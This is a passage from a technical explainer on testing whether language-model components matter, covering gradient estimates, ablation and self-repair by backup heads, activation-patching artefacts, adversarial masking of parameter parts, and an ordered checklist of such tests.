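where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. Its score was 1.32, so the check would have caught it.

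Adding the curvature term often improves the estimate, but it doesn't help with the flat function above, where the second derivative at x = 2 is also zero. Measuring the slope at several points between the full signal and its removal works better. With five steps from x = 2 to x = 0, the slope is 0 at the first three points and 1 at the last two, which gives an estimated drop of 0.8 instead of the true 1. In GPT-2, on a task of choosing the right name, Zhang and Wang's five-step version cut the average error for the five most important components from 18% to 3% of the range of true effects. On factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, it only cut the error from 52% to 41%, so important cases still need a direct test.

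### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation needs no linear approximation, but other parts of the network may compensate for what the researcher removes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

An attention head's direct effect is what it adds straight to the correct token's logit. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Normalization may account for as much as 30% of it. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream, so the next normalization step enlarges everything that remains. Setting a helpful head's output to zero sometimes raised the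 correct logit.

Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads in GPT-2 small help the model predict "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

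Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in the intact model. For example, suppose the output is min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1, and a third part, c, is not connected to the output. The gradient is zero for both b and c, and removing either one changes nothing. But once a is gone, removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing c still has no effect.

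Gong and colleagues' remedy is to remove the main components first and measure how much each remaining component's effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation and 50% for chance. The method only works if the researcher knows what to remove first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%.

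Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair differently. In their account, many later parts oppose the main signal all the time, and removing that signal merely stops the opposition. They tested this by changing the signal gradually instead of deleting it, and modelled a later part's contribution to the answer as

contribution = baseline + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal carries no information about the answer, and −1 when it indicates the opposite answer. Of the 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the part opposes the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the response at other values reasonably well. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed such a line, so "dormant" may be the wrong word for some backups.

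On either account, a small effect from one ablation is weak evidence that a component does little. Removing the signal in stages is more informative, because an effect that grows in proportion to the amount removed suggests a constant gain, while a sudden jump suggests a threshold. It also avoids relying on a single replacement value, such as zero or the average, since different values can disturb the model by very different amounts.

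### Activation patching and dormant pathways

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computes for another input. The new activation is realistic if the researcher replaces the whole activation. Replacing only the part along one direction can create a combination that no input produces, which can make an irrelevant signal look important.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first differs between two inputs, but no later layer uses it. The second can change the output, but is zero for both inputs.

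| Activation | First entry (unread) | Second entry (read) |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Input 2, patched along the diagonal | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2, patched completely | 1 | 0 |

The two inputs differ along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, because their first entries differ, but moving input 2 along it changes both entries. The patch therefore turns on the second entry and changes the output, although the model uses neither entry to tell the inputs apart. A complete patch has no effect.

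Makelov and colleagues patched one learned direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which seemed to show that the layer carried information about the position of names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a similar case in which adding the average difference between two classes flips a decision by activating a neuron that is inactive on every natural example. Moving the patched activation back among natural ones removes the effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues questioned whether such cases are common in practice.

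Patching the whole activation is a useful check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when the response is approximately linear, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. In the example, patching along the other diagonal changes the second entry by −1, which cancels the +1. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer to a question about a film review three times as far as patching the whole activation did, so the remaining directions must have pushed it back. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole activation rather than to produce ever larger effects.

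A complete patch with no effect does not quite prove that every part is irrelevant, because two parts that the model uses could cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that this happens in every MLP layer where their construction would find such a direction.

### Influence per unit and total importance

Many disagreements about whether a signal is "important" mix up its gain and its total effect. Mohapatra and Bassett measure them separately:

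influence = (z₊ − z₋) / 2s

importance = m − m_replaced

Researchers measure influence by pushing a component's output by s in each direction and recording the response z of a later component. They measure importance by replacing the component's whole activation with its average and recording the fall in the margin m. A signal with a gain of 5 and a norm of 0.001 has a high influence but an effect of only 0.005. That effect is negligible, but it would not be if another input made the signal's norm a thousand times larger.

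They measure pushes and responses in standard deviations of each component's ordinary variation, so their influence measure is not quite gain per unit of length. Both influence and importance changed with the question. The pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance in all four models they compared, but a single location in the residual stream dominated the importance scores. When they compared only the attention heads, influence changed more in two models and importance changed more in the other two.

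### Removing parts in the worst combination

Even a careful test of one signal gives little information about the combined effect of thousands. Suppose a model has 10,000 minor parts, each of which raises or lowers a logit by 0.01 at random. Removing all of them typically changes the logit by about 1, because most of the effects cancel. But if an adversary removes only the parts that raise the logit, about 5,000 of them, it falls by about 50. Choosing what to remove thus lets the adversary add up small effects, as an attacker does with small changes to pixels.

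Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use such an adversary to train and test their explanations. Their method, developed at the AI company Goodfire, splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts. For every token, a second network gives each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each part by a mask m, where

g ≤ m ≤ 1

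A part with g = 1 must be kept, while a part with g = 0 may be kept, removed or shrunk by any amount. Training penalises the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the masked model. Some masks are random, and others come from a PGD-style search for the most damaging masks.

This is stricter than removing every unimportant part at once. If one part adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Braun and colleagues count both as important. They want to combine explanations of different inputs, so parts needed on one input must not interfere on another.

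Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In the paper version of the same work, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report that an average token needs 205 of the roughly 10,000 parts in use. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched in two ways for the parts responsible for this prediction.

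| Parts kept | All other parts removed | Worst combination found |
|---|---|---|
| 6, chosen without an adversary | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, chosen with an adversary | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts produce the right word but do not suppress other pathways that would produce different words, and the adversary can leave those pathways in place. They are therefore not a complete explanation, even though the model does better with them alone than with all its parts.

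A second example suggests that the adversary finds real dependencies. The model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547, and removing the second-layer parts that write attention's output at that token cuts this to 0.015. In the reduced set of parts, removing the same attention outputs left the probability at almost 1 when all the supposedly unimportant parts were also removed. Under adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, much closer to the real model's 0.015.

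The decomposition still fails under a longer adversarial search. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of parts labeled unimportant therefore changes the output drastically. Requiring complete robustness may be too strict, because an adversary can also exploit random interference from parts that the model does not really use. Braun and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which removals a researcher might actually make, and on which inputs.

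Formal verification replaces the search with a proof. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) compare a full network with a copy that holds the removed parts at fixed values. A verification program proves that the two networks' outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input in a continuous region. The proof can also cover every value the removed parts could take on inputs in that region. Reduced networks chosen by testing sample inputs could fail after even tiny changes to those inputs. Hadad and colleagues tested only vision models, so this is not yet an option for large language models.

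### An order for the tests

A researcher can start with cheap tests and stop as soon as one finds a large effect.

1. Choose the behaviour, the largest acceptable change in the output, and a set of inputs that includes rare cases. This prevents a good average from hiding damage to that behaviour.
2. Measure the signal's norm on the inputs where it is present. If a proven limit on the gain, multiplied by the norm, is below the acceptable change, the signal is safe to ignore wherever the limit applies. Otherwise the norm rules out nothing.
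3. Multiply the gradient by the signal at several points between its full strength and zero. Low values make a large effect unlikely along that path, apart from thresholds between the points.
4. Remove the signal in stages, and compare the damage with that of covariance-matched noise of the same length. A small effect throughout rules out a large net effect in the intact model on the tested inputs.
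5. Replace the whole signal with its value from contrasting inputs. If nothing changes, the model probably does not use the signal to tell those inputs apart, unless parts of it cancel or other components compensate.
6. Repeat the removal after deleting the main components behind the behaviour, and again together with every other signal that the explanation leaves out. This can rule out a backup for those components and a build-up of small effects in that particular combination.
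7. Search for the most damaging combination of partial removals, and for inputs that make it worse. If the search finds nothing, it rules out only weaknesses that a search of that strength would find.

All seven steps are needed to support a claim that a behaviour has been completely explained. If the goal is a faster model, it is reasonable to skip the steps on patching and backups and test the whole set of planned removals directly.
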